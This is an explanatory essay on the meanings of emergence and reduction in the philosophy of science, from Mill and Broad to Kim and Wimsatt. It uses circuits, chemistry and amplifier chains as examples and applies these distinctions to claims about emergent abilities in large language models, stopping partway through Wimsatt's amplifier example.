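# Emergence redefined to fit reductionism, and the emergent abilities of large AI models

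## What emergence and reduction mean

In the broadest sense, a property is emergent when a system has it but the parts on their own do not. Water is wet, for example, although a single water molecule is not. Reduction means explaining a system by its parts and their interactions. Many scientists see no conflict between the two and expect to explain emergent properties in this way. An older philosophical tradition reserves "emergent" for properties that no account of the parts could explain, so in that sense nothing can be both emergent and reducible. Since 2022, machine-learning researchers have also applied the word to abilities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and readers can easily mistake which sense is meant.

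### An oscillator as a test case

In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006) illustrates the disagreement with an electronic oscillator. Its components are a resistor, which turns electrical energy into heat; a capacitor, which stores charge; and an inductor, a coil of wire that opposes changes in the current through it. When they are connected in a closed loop with a voltage source, the current swings back and forth. None of the components oscillates on its own.

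Textbook circuit theory gives the behaviour of the loop from the resistance $R$, the capacitance $C$ and the inductance $L$. The voltages across the three components must add up to the voltage $V$ of the source, so the charge $q$ on the capacitor obeys

$$L\frac{d^2q}{dt^2} + R\frac{dq}{dt} + \frac{q}{C} = V$$

If $R$ is smaller than $2\sqrt{L/C}$ and the source is steady, the charge swings with a frequency of

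$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{1}{LC} - \frac{R^2}{4L^2}}$$

For a coil of 10 millihenries, a capacitor of 1 microfarad and a resistor of 20 ohms, that comes to about 1,580 swings a second. With a resistor of more than 200 ohms, the charge moves gradually to its final value without swinging. Even below 200 ohms, the swings die away as the resistor uses up the energy, so a working oscillator needs a way to replace it. The wiring matters as much as the values. If the same three components are ideal and each is connected straight across the terminals of the source, the capacitor charges at once, the current in the coil climbs steadily, and nothing oscillates.

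Oscillation is an emergent property of the circuit under the definition that the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) takes from scientific practice in *Emergence*. He defines an emergent property as one that the whole system has but its individual parts do not. Mass and charge are not emergent under this definition, because the whole merely has the sum of what the parts have. McKenzie discusses irreducibility as one of a dozen further characteristics that people have attached to emergence, but he leaves it out of the definition. He has systems of many parts in mind, and the circuit has four, but he treats the number of parts that emergence needs as an open question.

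Scientists use the word "emergent" in different ways, as McKenzie notes. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because a designer aimed at the behaviour from the start. They contrast these systems with a quartz crystal, which produces a voltage under pressure although nobody designed it to. Someone who thinks this way might decline to call Wimsatt's circuit emergent because it was designed, while still accepting that its parts explain what it does.

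The oscillator circuit is not a case of emergence if emergence is defined as irreducibility. The British philosopher C. D. Broad wrote in 1925, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, that nobody could deduce the characteristic properties of an emergent whole, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. But an electrical engineer can deduce the oscillator's frequency in a few lines. Wimsatt concludes that the circuit is intuitively a case of emergence, "though it can't be if we tie emergence to ...". He proposes instead to call a property emergent when it depends on how the parts are organized, and gives four tests for this dependence.

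The two sides agree on every fact about the circuit, including what it contains, what it does and why. They disagree about what the word "emergent" should imply, and in particular whether it should imply that explanation by the parts has failed.

### Three claims that go by the name of reductionism

The word "reduction" causes as much confusion as "emergence". For Wimsatt, a reductive explanation of a property shows how it arises from the properties of the parts and the interactions among them. The explanation must be causal, but it need not be deductive or cite laws of nature, so an account of which molecules in a cell act on which others can qualify. The oscillator also meets the stricter standard, since its theory is deductive.

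It is easy to forget that a reductive explanation in Wimsatt's sense includes the interactions between components, such as the wiring diagram of a circuit. If reduction means explaining the circuit from a list of its components alone, it fails almost everywhere, but that is a much weaker finding than a failure of reduction in Wimsatt's sense.

Reductionism, as a general doctrine, can mean at least three things. The most modest is that wholes consist of nothing but their parts. In biology, this means that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) describes some version of this view as the default among philosophers and biologists today. Its old rival, vitalism, which held that forces outside physics and chemistry govern living things, is mostly of historical interest.

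A stronger claim is that the parts also explain the whole. An even stronger claim is that this explanation makes the higher-level sciences dispensable. Molecular biology could then in principle replace the rest of biology, and perhaps physics could replace molecular biology. Wimsatt attributes a view like this to the physicist Steven Weinberg and to Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and dismisses it as "nothing-but-ism". He accepts that it would be justified for a property such as mass, which is merely an aggregate of the parts' properties, but objects that its defenders extend it to systems where organization matters.

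People often slide from one of these claims to the next, and the slide is not valid. Broad himself accepted that the parts and their arrangement completely determine an emergent property; he denied that anyone could deduce it from them. Composition therefore does not hand over explanation, at least not without further argument. (*Reductionism in Biology* divides the field a little differently, and separates out the methodological advice to study living things at the lowest possible level. It finds no straightforward entailment between its types of reductionism either.)

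Explanation does not make the higher-level science dispensable either. The equation for the circuit also describes a weight bouncing on a spring with friction, with mass in place of inductance, friction in place of resistance and the spring's stiffness in place of $1/C$. An engineer can therefore use the same theory of oscillation for a radio and a car's suspension. A complete description of the electrons in the copper would not show that likeness. In *Reductionism and its heuristics*, Wimsatt calls explaining higher levels by lower-level mechanisms a legitimate and powerful strategy, but considers eliminating the higher levels generally ill-conceived.

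Explanation also differs from prediction, because a property that nobody predicted can still have a reductive explanation. McKenzie notes that even a physicist who knows exactly how the atoms in a solid are arranged finds it extremely difficult to predict whether the material will be a magnet, a metal, an insulator or a superconductor. Physicists have nonetheless explained many such properties after experiments revealed them.

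### Supervenience and levels

Philosophers use the term supervenience for a kind of dependence that need not come with an explanation. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forgery that matches an El Greco molecule for molecule. The forgery must have the same colours and shapes as the original, so those properties supervene on the physical details of the canvas. Its price does not supervene on them, because the forgery could sell for a different amount.

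The oscillator's frequency supervenes on its components and wiring, which means that two circuits with the same components and wiring must oscillate at the same frequency. But circuits with the same frequency can have different components. If the resistance is negligible, doubling the inductance and halving the capacitance leaves the frequency unchanged, because only the product $LC$ matters.

Everyone agrees that reduction requires supervenience, but supervenience is not enough for reduction on any view that requires a reduction to explain something. For example, the electrical and thermal conductivities of metals vary together by a law of physics, so each supervenes on the other. Yet neither explains the other, since electrons carry both the charge and much of the heat. *Supervenience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports a similar worry, now decades old, that supervenience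 may be only a sign that one thing determines another and may leave open what does the determining.

In philosophy, a property is irreducibly emergent (often called "strongly emergent") if it depends on a system's parts, usually in the sense of supervening on them, but nobody could explain it from those parts even in principle. Reductionists and people who believe in such properties both accept supervenience, so evidence for it cannot decide between them.

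The choice of base also matters. Two organisms with the same genes and the same bodies can differ in fitness, their capacity to survive and reproduce, if they live in different places, so fitness supervenes on the organism and its environment together. Wimsatt thinks that philosophers of mind too often look only inside the system, and that scientists regularly make the same mistake with fitness.

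"Higher" and "lower" refer to levels of organization, which are roughly layers defined by how parts make up wholes: molecules make up cells, cells make up tissues, and so on. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed a single hierarchy of six levels for all of science, from elementary particles to social groups, each with its own science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) lists problems with this scheme. Cognitive neuroscience spans several levels, and blood, supposedly a tissue, contains water and vitamins directly, not only as parts of cells. Many philosophers now prefer a local notion, in which a mechanism is one level above its own working parts and its levels need not line up with those of another mechanism.

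The local notion suits reductive explanation because an explanation rarely has to describe a system down to its smallest parts. Wimsatt asks that an explanation specify a bottom level, the lowest at which specific parts help explain the phenomenon, and a top level broad enough to include everything relevant. To explain why a gene's position affects its action, a biologist has to describe how groups of genes share a control mechanism, but not the atomic physics of the chemical bonds.

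### Language models and the claim of 2022

A large language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Numbers called parameters determine how the network computes these probabilities. The largest version of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

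Training sets the parameters. The network receives a passage from a huge collection of text and assigns its probabilities, and a training algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly so that the token that really came next would have been more probable. Engineers repeat this an enormous number of times. They track progress with the pre-training loss, the average error over the text:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

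where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual $i$-th token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it a half would have a loss of 0.69. Nobody writes in rules for grammar or arithmetic. Krakauer and colleagues remark that many people were surprised to see this procedure lead to writing computer code, recalling facts and imitating any style.

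Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the amount of computation, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. Training the largest GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The three measures usually rise together, but not always. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the same company's Gopher but used a similar amount of computation. For such reasons, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) warn in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that no single measure captures scale. Loss falls with scale along smooth curves, known as scaling laws, which researchers have fitted across more than seven orders of magnitude.

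Loss does not show whether a model can add, so researchers test abilities like this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. BIG-Bench, which many research groups built together, contains more than 200 tasks, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Testers often put a few solved examples before the question, a method called few-shot prompting, which does not change the model's parameters.

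The composition claim is about as certain for large AI models as it is for any system. A language model consists of its parameters and the operations that use them, and engineers can read every parameter. Two copies with the same parameters give the same probabilities for the same text, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. Whether anyone can use the parameters to explain what the model does is a separate and much harder question.

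Wei and colleagues claimed in 2022 that some abilities do not improve smoothly with scale as the loss does. Scores on certain tasks stay near chance as models grow, then rise well above it past some threshold of scale. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Krakauer and colleagues repeat a much-cited example, a test of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The last step is a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between, so the figures alone cannot show how abrupt the change was.

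If a reader takes "emergent" in Broad's sense, the claim implies that no study of the model's 175 billion parameters, however complete, could explain how it adds. The figures don't support that. They compare the scores of models of different sizes, and don't show whether the parts of any one model account for its score.

In Wimsatt's sense, the claim would be that addition depends on how the parameters are organized. This is very plausible, but it is just as plausible for the model that scores 8%, and it would still be plausible if the scores had climbed in a straight line, because Wimsatt's definition does not require a sudden change. In physics, too, sudden changes and new qualities do not always occur together. The density of water jumps when it boils, but McKenzie sees no qualitative difference between a liquid and a gas, and other materials acquire new properties gradually as they cool.

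Wei and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion, that nobody could have predicted these abilities simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. That leaves room for other kinds of prediction, and for a full explanation afterwards. If the problem is only that new abilities can't be predicted from one kind of curve, developers deciding what to do about the next, larger model can look for a better measurement or examine the network itself, whereas if its new abilities were beyond explanation, they could only build it and find out.

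## The philosophical notion: properties that cannot be reduced

The idea that people can discover some properties of a whole only by making it and observing it grew out of nineteenth-century thinking about chemistry. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), described two ways in which causes combine. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Each cause has its full effect, and the joint effect is the sum of the separate ones. Mill called this the mechanical mode. In the chemical mode, which he considered the exception, the joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects, and new laws describe it. Mill thought such laws governed the behaviour of living things, adding to the laws of physics without replacing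 them.

George Henry Lewes, another English philosopher, introduced the word in 1875, when he contrasted "emergent" effects with "resultant" ones. The biologist C. Lloyd Morgan later summarized what Mill and Lewes had in common. In a passage quoted in *Making Sense of Emergence*, by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1999), Morgan described resultant properties as "additive and subtractive only, and predictable", and emergent ones as new and unpredictable.

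Morgan's summary combines two tests: whether a property is predictable, and whether it is a sum of the components' properties. The oscillator's frequency is predictable but is not such a sum, so Kim had to choose between the tests, and he chose predictability. He argues that a property that follows from the parts is resultant, however long and difficult the calculation. In a note he remarks that Wimsatt's notion of aggregativity (roughly, that a property does not depend on how the parts are organized) better fits Morgan's talk of adding and subtracting, but he sets it aside.

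### Broad's definition

C. D. Broad gave the notion its most exact form in *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), a book based on lectures he had delivered at Cambridge two years earlier. In the chapter *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* he considers a whole that consists of parts A, B and C in a relation R, and writes it as R(A, B, C). The theory of emergence, as he defines it, makes four assertions about certain wholes of this kind:

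1. They consist of A, B and C in the relation R.
2. All wholes with the same kinds of parts in the same kind of relation have certain characteristic properties.
3. A, B and C can also occur in wholes where the relation is of a different kind.
4. Nobody could deduce the characteristic properties, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes that do not have the form R(A, B, C).

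Only the last assertion is false under what Broad calls a mechanistic theory. He makes clear elsewhere in the chapter that the person attempting the deduction also knows the proportions and arrangement of the parts in the whole. For the oscillator, that person would have the wiring diagram.

Even knowing how the parts are arranged is not enough without a law for how they behave together. Broad's example is two taps that fill a tank. Someone who has measured the flow from each tap separately can't be sure that both together will deliver the sum. If the taps share a pipe, each may run more slowly when both are open. If one runs hot and the other cold, the volume changes when the water mixes. People usually overlook the need for such a law because they have learned from other cases how such things combine. So for Broad the important question is whether laws learned from other wholes apply to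 the one being studied.

A person who has never seen a clock can work out how it will behave from its construction and the general laws of springs and rigid bodies. Broad thought chemistry offered the most plausible contrast. So far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist could not deduce the behaviour of common salt from studying sodium, chlorine and other compounds of each, such as sodium sulphate and silver chloride. The same was true of silver chloride. Broad called the law connecting its properties with those of silver and chlorine "unique and ultimate". He meant that chemists could discover the law only by studying samples of silver chloride, and could extend it only to other samples of silver chloride. They could not derive it by filling in particular values in a general law of compounds, or by combining a law for all silver compounds with another for all chlorine compounds.

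Broad said it was controversial whether the theory of emergence applied to anything, and he thought it very probable that all atoms consist of the same electrified particles in different arrangements.

### Unpredictable in principle, or merely surprising

Broad did not want his definition of emergence to depend on human limitations. A compound's properties are not emergent just because chemists cannot predict them when the mathematics is too hard or the atoms are too small to see. He therefore replaced the physicist Ernest Rutherford with a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce the properties of silver chloride without examining a sample. It has to examine one, as a human chemist does, if those properties are emergent.

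The philosopher David Chalmers (2006), in *Strong and weak emergence*, draws the same line in current terms. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent, in his usage, if those truths are unexpected given the lower-level principles. Chalmers observes that philosophers mostly discuss the strong notion and scientists the weak one. (Others use "weak" differently. Mark Bedau ties it to simulation, and Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, to compatibility with a wholly physical world.)

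Surprise depends on what the observer already knows. A new magnet may surprise a physicist but not the archangel. Irreducible emergence is supposed to be a fact about the world that even the archangel could not predict.

An irreducibly emergent property can also be predictable. Kim separates inductive prediction, which relies on having seen the property before, from theoretical prediction, which relies only on knowledge of the parts and their laws. Emergentists deny only that emergent properties can be predicted theoretically. Once chemists have examined some silver chloride, they can confidently predict how the next batch will behave, whether or not its properties are emergent. Successful forecasts are therefore no evidence against irreducible emergence, and it is only weakly supported by failed ones.

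### Kim's two conditions

In *Emergence: Core ideas and issues* (2006), Kim proposes two conditions that any concept of emergence must meet to be true to the tradition of Morgan and Broad. An emergent property must supervene on the properties of the parts, and it must not be reducible to them.

Not everyone has accepted the condition of supervenience. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick describes a radical kind of emergence without it, in which two systems could match molecule for molecule and yet only one be a live mouse. Kim replies that this is not emergence, and Broad would have agreed. Kim argues that if pain sometimes accompanied a certain brain state and sometimes didn't, for no reason, nobody would have grounds for claiming that pain emerges from that state.

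The condition of irreducibility needs a test of reduction, and Kim's has three steps:

1. Define the property by its causal role, that is, by what brings it about and what it brings about in turn.
2. Find what fills that role in the system.
3. Find a theory, at the level of the parts, that explains how it does so.

His example is the gene. Biologists can define a gene as whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring. Research found that DNA does this, and molecular biology explains how. That leaves no further question about why organisms with suitable DNA have genes, because having a gene is having something that does this job.

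The definition replaces a law that would otherwise need explaining. Suppose a neuroscientist knows only that whenever certain nerve fibres fire, a person feels pain. Together with the fact that Jones's fibres are firing, this law implies that Jones is in pain. The philosopher Ernest Nagel's older account of reduction allowed such "bridge laws" as premises. Kim objects that emergentists wanted to know why that law holds, and why the firing goes with pain and not with an itch. Suppose instead that being in pain means being in some state that injury causes and that causes wincing and avoidance. If a neural state N has these causes and effects in people, and Jones is in state N, then Jones is in pain. This derivation uses a definition and some facts about nerves and behaviour, but no separate law about pain.

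Kim thought many mental capacities, including perception and reasoning, would pass the test, and that engineers had arguably already built devices with some of them. A language model's ability to add three-digit numbers passes the first step almost trivially, because the ability is just giving the right sum when asked. Finding what fills that role inside the network, and explaining how, may be very hard, but Kim counts those steps as scientific research. A property fails his test only if nobody can define it by a causal role.

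Whether a property can be reduced depends a lot on how it is defined. Kim admits that the boundary between what defines a property and what people have merely found out about it is vague and shifts with practice. An opponent of a reduction can always object that the definition left out what needed explaining, and philosophers have made this objection about pain for decades.

### Would irreducible properties do anything?

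The early emergentists thought that emergent properties had effects. Morgan wrote that physical events take a different course where life is present. Samuel Alexander, another British emergentist, joked that a property with no effects "might as well, and undoubtedly would in time be abolished". Kim, however, argues that irreducible properties would have no effects.

Suppose that a pain, which emerges from neural state P, leads to a decision to take a painkiller, which emerges from a later neural state P\*. Once P\* occurs, the decision occurs too, whatever happened before. So the pain can bring about the decision only by bringing about P\*, just as a painkiller relieves pain only by changing the state of the nerves. Philosophers call this downward causation, because a higher-level property has an effect at a lower level. But P already seems to be enough to bring about P\*. The pain can't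 be a link in a causal chain from P to P\* either, because in Kim's view P does not cause the pain, so the pain is left with no causal role.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the argument into five premises. Each has its opponents:

1. Emergent properties depend on their bases: they occur only when some base property occurs, and the base guarantees them at that moment. Some emergentists reply that the base *causes* the emergent property over time, which would make it a genuine link in a causal chain. They give up supervenience in Kim's sense.
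2. Emergent properties are real. Eliminativists deny this. On such a view, talk about higher-level properties may still be a useful way to describe arrangements of particles. That is easier to accept for tornadoes than for one's own toothache.
3. Emergent properties have effects. Epiphenomenalists deny this, and hold that the brain produces feelings which produce nothing further. Awkwardly, a feeling of pain would then play no part in explaining why people believe that they are in pain.
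4. Emergent properties are distinct from their bases. Kim rejects this premise and opts for reduction. The philosophers Cynthia Macdonald and Graham Macdonald take a middle course. They hold that each occurrence of pain is identical with some physical occurrence, although pain in general is not the same as any one kind of physical state. There is then only one cause, and nothing for it to compete with.
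5. Every physical effect has a purely physical cause, an assumption known as causal closure. Defenders of irreducible emergence commonly deny it and hold that some events in the brain would not happen without the emergent property's own contribution.

Anyone who accepts all five has to say that emergent causes duplicate physical ones, as when two people throw rocks independently and both hit the target at the same instant. Some philosophers find this harmless, because a pain and its neural base are much more closely related than the two rocks are. Kim answers that emergentists wanted emergent properties to contribute something new, which a duplicate cause doesn't do.

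Someone who believes in irreducible emergence and wants it to make a causal difference has one serious option, which is to deny closure. Kim sometimes argues as if he did not need closure as a premise. He reasons that P guarantees the pain and the pain is enough for P\*, so P is enough for P\*. But P might be enough only because of what the pain adds, so this does not show that the pain has no effect. That conclusion follows only if physical causes can produce P\* by themselves.

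Denying closure is consistent with physics. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin pointed out in 1992 that the basic equations of physics take forces or energies as inputs and do not rule out a force that appears only in complex systems. The denial can in principle be tested. If closure fails in the brain, physicists tracking its particles would at some point find some moving in ways that the laws that hold elsewhere did not predict. McLaughlin considered the historical record and concluded that "there is not a scintilla of evidence" for such forces, though some emergentists disagree.

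### What quantum chemistry removed and what it left

Broad had set out in advance what would count against emergence in chemistry. If all atoms consist of electrified particles, and these obey the same elementary laws and combine by one law however complicated the whole, then the archangel can deduce the behaviour of every element and compound. Physicists found such a law almost at once. In the quantum mechanics that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926, the properties of a molecule follow from an expression for its energy:

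$$\hat{H} = -\sum_k \frac{\hbar^2}{2m_k}\nabla_k^2 + \sum_{k<l}\frac{q_k q_l}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 r_{kl}}$$

The index $k$ runs over all the nuclei and electrons, $m_k$ and $q_k$ are their masses and charges, $r_{kl}$ is the distance between particles $k$ and $l$, and $\hbar$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants of nature. The first sum gives the energy of motion, and the second gives the energy of electrical attraction or repulsion between each pair of particles. The law has the same form for common salt and silver chloride. To get from the first to the second, we replace each sodium nucleus, which has 11 units of charge, with a heavier silver nucleus, which has 47, and add 36 electrons for each one.

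Silver chloride turned out to be a special case, obtained by putting particular values into a general law. Broad had said only that nobody knew of such a law. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind together, which no study of single hydrogen atoms had revealed. Chemists still rely on approximations for a compound like silver chloride, because nobody can solve the equation exactly and heavy atoms need corrections from the theory of relativity. This difficulty does not make the compound's properties emergent in Broad's sense, since his archangel could do any calculation.

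Biology was explained in the same way some decades later. Gillett, in *Reduction and Emergence in Science and Philosophy*, describes how quantum mechanics and molecular biology settled the older dispute among scientists by explaining chemical and biological phenomena by their components. Scientists on both sides of today's debate about emergence accept such explanations but disagree about what they imply. The emergentists' hypothesis was coherent, but the evidence went against it, and Kim calls their choice of examples an understandable mistake. A few philosophers have nevertheless reopened the question for chemistry and biology.

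One of Broad's examples of emergence survives even if chemistry is mechanistic. In that case, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, in what proportions, and that ammonia dissolves readily in water. The archangel could even deduce what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But Broad insisted that the archangel could not know that ammonia has the smell it has, or any smell, without smelling it or hearing about it from someone else. He concluded that the laws connecting smells and colours with the movements of particles are emergent, whether or not the laws of chemistry are.

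Chalmers holds that there is "exactly one clear case of a strongly emergent phenomenon", which is consciousness. He suggests that the laws connecting physical processes with experience are basic laws that do not follow from the laws of physics. Kim also considers the felt qualities of experience the most promising candidates, because he does not believe that anyone can define them by a causal role. He points out that engineers can imagine how to design a machine that perceives or reasons, but have no idea how to begin designing one that feels pain, except by copying something that already does.

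Functionalists disagree, because they hold that the causal role of pain is all there is to being in pain. In 2006 Kim still called theirs the orthodox view of mind and body. If they are right, pain is as reducible as the gene. Brain research alone can't easily settle this, because the two sides could agree on which neural state goes with pain and still dispute whether a definition by causal role captures it. Broad's archangel example doesn't prove anything either, since he takes it as obvious that the archangel would fail. If Kim is right about both feelings and causation, the only remaining candidate for irreducible emergence is a property that has no effect on what anyone does.

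### What emergentists wanted from the word

Broad introduced emergence as an alternative to vitalism and mechanism, which he thought biologists had wrongly accepted as the only options. Vitalists such as Hans Driesch explained life by a special ingredient, an "entelechy", found only in living things. Mechanists held that anyone with enough knowledge could deduce the behaviour of organisms from the chemistry of non-living matter. Broad objected to vitalism that nobody had ever isolated an entelechy or moved one from a living man into a corpse. Emergence allowed him to say that an organism contains only ordinary chemical compounds, while denying that anyone could deduce its behaviour from how those compounds behave elsewhere.

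Broad wanted the word to mark a limit on the unity of science. If there are emergent properties, no amount of calculation from physics will yield all of chemistry or biology, and each level has some laws that people can learn only by studying that level. But he also held that scientists' everyday practice does not reveal whether such properties exist. Chemistry made great progress before anyone had a theory of electrons, and physiologists study living bodies directly whatever they believe about reduction. He concluded that chemists and physiologists have to proceed as if their subjects had emergent properties. A word for scientists' need to study wholes as well as parts therefore does not have to imply anything about what the archangel could deduce.

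Kim offers his two conditions as a benchmark for newer definitions. A definition that keeps supervenience but allows reduction departs from the tradition on the point that separated Broad from the mechanists, which is why critics accuse Wimsatt of changing the subject. It also gives up the claim that emergent properties have causal powers that the parts and their organization do not account for. Kim does not think this departure refutes a definition, since a new concept may still be interesting and useful. He also thinks the traditional concept has a serious weakness, because its two conditions tell us hardly anything positive about what emergence is. To call a property irreducible is only to say what it is not, and if its dependence on the parts is a brute fact, we can learn nothing more about why it depends on them.

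## Wimsatt's proposal: emergence as dependence on organization

Kim tested definitions of emergence against the tradition of Morgan and Broad, whereas Wimsatt tests them against the properties that scientists call emergent today. *Aggregativity* (Wimsatt 1997) lists traffic jams, the way genes jointly affect an organism's fitness, and the properties of water compared with those of hydrogen and oxygen, among other examples. He argues that scientists can explain each of these properties by the parts and their organization. He returned to the subject in *Emergence as Non-Aggregativity and the Biases of Reductionisms* (2000) and in the 2006 paper that contains the oscillator.

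One of his examples comes from the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, who found more than three centuries ago that pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into a common rhythm. Each pendulum shakes the beam slightly, and the shaking speeds up or slows down the others. The clocks settle on a weighted average of the periods they would have alone, so their errors partly cancel. If one clock gains six seconds a day, another loses four, and both count equally in the average, the pair gains one second a day. Nothing in either clock alone sets this rhythm, and it disappears if they hang from separate walls. Yet physicists can derive it from the pendulums and the beam, using the theory of coupled oscillators.

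From such examples Wimsatt argues as follows:

1. Scientists' central examples of emergence have reductive explanations.
2. If emergence means irreducibility, none of these examples is a case of emergence.
3. A definition that excludes too many central examples is wrong.
4. So emergence needs a definition that is consistent with reduction.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Wimsatt writes, "Not every counterexample kills an analysis, but too many which are too central do." But people sometimes give up central examples when they learn more. Whales were once a standard example of a fish, and a definition of "fish" is not wrong because it excludes them. A follower of Broad could likewise give up water as an example of emergence, since it looked emergent until physicists explained it.

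Wimsatt answers that scientists still call a property emergent after they have explained it, as in the study of chaos, artificial life and connectionist models (an older name for neural networks). McKenzie's definition, taken from scientific practice, supports him. This makes a good case about what scientists mean by the word, but it does not show that Broad's concept is incoherent or that nothing fits it, and Wimsatt does not claim that it does. He sets aside the felt qualities of experience, and suggests that opponents of reduction should welcome his definition because it removes the many explicable cases and lets them concentrate on whatever is left.

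### Levins's three kinds of system

Wimsatt built his definition on a distinction made by the theoretical biologist Richard Levins, who divided systems into aggregate, composed and evolved ones in his 1970 essay *Complexity*. Wimsatt and Levins taught together at the University of Chicago in 1971. The first version of Wimsatt's definition appeared in a set of class handouts.

In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the properties of the parts, such as a mean or a variance. One example is the average weight of the cattle in a herd. Levins noted that the parts can interact physically, and that the interaction is irrelevant only for some problems. Cattle pushing one another doesn't affect their average weight, but it matters for predicting where the herd will go next.

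His example of a composed system is an engineer's circuit. The way the parts are connected determines what the system does, so statistics of the parts are no longer enough. But an engineer can still learn everything about each part by studying it alone, because each part changes only the signal that passes through them all, not how the other parts respond.

In an evolved system the parts have developed together, and it may be hard to decide what the parts are. For instance, an anatomist assigns bone marrow to the skeleton, while an immunologist counts it as part of the immune system. Wimsatt approaches such systems by using several descriptions at once, each of which divides the organism differently, and then working out how the parts in one affect the parts in another.

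Wimsatt traces much of the confusion about reductionism, including the "nothing-but-ism" of Crick and Weinberg, to treating composed systems as if they were aggregates. He therefore draws the boundary of emergence between aggregates and composed systems, so a circuit counts as emergent, whereas Broad would have classed it as a mechanism. Evolved systems raise a different difficulty from Broad's emergent wholes, although they may sound closer to them than circuits do. Broad took the parts for granted and asked whether anyone could deduce the behaviour of the whole from them, whereas Levins was asking how to choose the parts.

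### Defining the absence of emergence

Parts can depend on one another in endlessly many ways, and Wimsatt saw no obvious way to list them. He found it easier to describe what a system is like when its organization makes no difference, and to call everything else emergent. Mathematicians similarly define a nonlinear equation as one that is not linear, without listing all the ways an equation can fail to be linear.

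He starts from a composition function, which is an equation that gives a system's property in terms of the properties of its parts. If a system $S$ has parts $s_1$ to $s_m$, and each part has properties $p_1$ to $p_n$, the equation has the form

$$P(S) = F\big(p_1(s_1),\dots,p_n(s_1);\ \dots\ ;\ p_1(s_m),\dots,p_n(s_m)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the property of the system and $F$ is the rule for combining the properties of the parts. For the mass of a brick wall, $F$ adds up the masses of the bricks. For the frequency of an oscillator with negligible resistance, $F$ is $1/(2\pi\sqrt{LC})$. Wimsatt treats the equation as an identity that scientists discover by investigation, so the mass of the wall is the same thing as the sum of the masses of the bricks.

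Only the properties of the parts appear inside the brackets. The form of $F$ already assumes how the oscillator is wired, so the same components wired differently need a different $F$. This dependence on wiring is easy to overlook in a finished equation.

A property is aggregative, in Wimsatt's terminology, if it meets four conditions:

1. Rearrangement: the property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or exchanges them for equivalent ones.
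2. Size: when someone adds or removes parts, the property changes only in amount, if it changes at all.
3. Regrouping: the property stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts the parts back together in different groups.
4. Interaction: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

The first three conditions have counterparts in arithmetic. Rearrangement corresponds to the rule that $a+b=b+a$, and regrouping to the rule that $(a+b)+c=a+(b+c)$. The size condition corresponds to keeping a running total, where each new total can be calculated from the previous one and the part just added.

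The mass of a brick wall meets all four conditions. A builder can shuffle the bricks without changing it. Removing a brick makes the wall lighter, but the wall still has a mass. Weighing the bricks by the pallet and adding the results gives the same total as weighing them one by one, and no brick becomes heavier or lighter because of its neighbours. The wall's ability to hold up a roof does not meet all four conditions, because it depends on how the bricks are arranged.

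A property is emergent in Wimsatt's sense if it fails at least one of the four conditions for aggregativity. He thinks the four together are sufficient for aggregativity, though he invites additions. He is less sure that all four are needed, since the conditions on rearrangement and regrouping seem closely connected, as do those on size and interaction. If one condition follows from the others, dropping it would not change which properties count as emergent.

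Wimsatt is less interested in the label "emergent" than in which conditions fail. A property that depends on the order of the parts needs a different explanation from one that appears only above a certain size.

### Four amplifiers

An amplifier multiplies the strength of a signal by a factor called its gain. Wimsatt uses a chain of amplifiers to illustrate his conditions. Suppose four of them, with gains of 2, 3, 5 and 4, are in series, so that each one feeds its output to the next. The total gain is

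$$2\times 3\times 5\times 4 = 120$$

The total gain is still 120 if the amplifiers are in the order 4, 2, 5, 3, so the chain meets the rearrangement condition. Removing the amplifier with a gain of 4 lowers the total gain to 30, which is a change in amount but not in kind. If the amplifiers with gains of 2 and 3 go in one box and those with gains of 4 and 5 go in another, the boxes have gains of 6 and 20, and the total is still 120.

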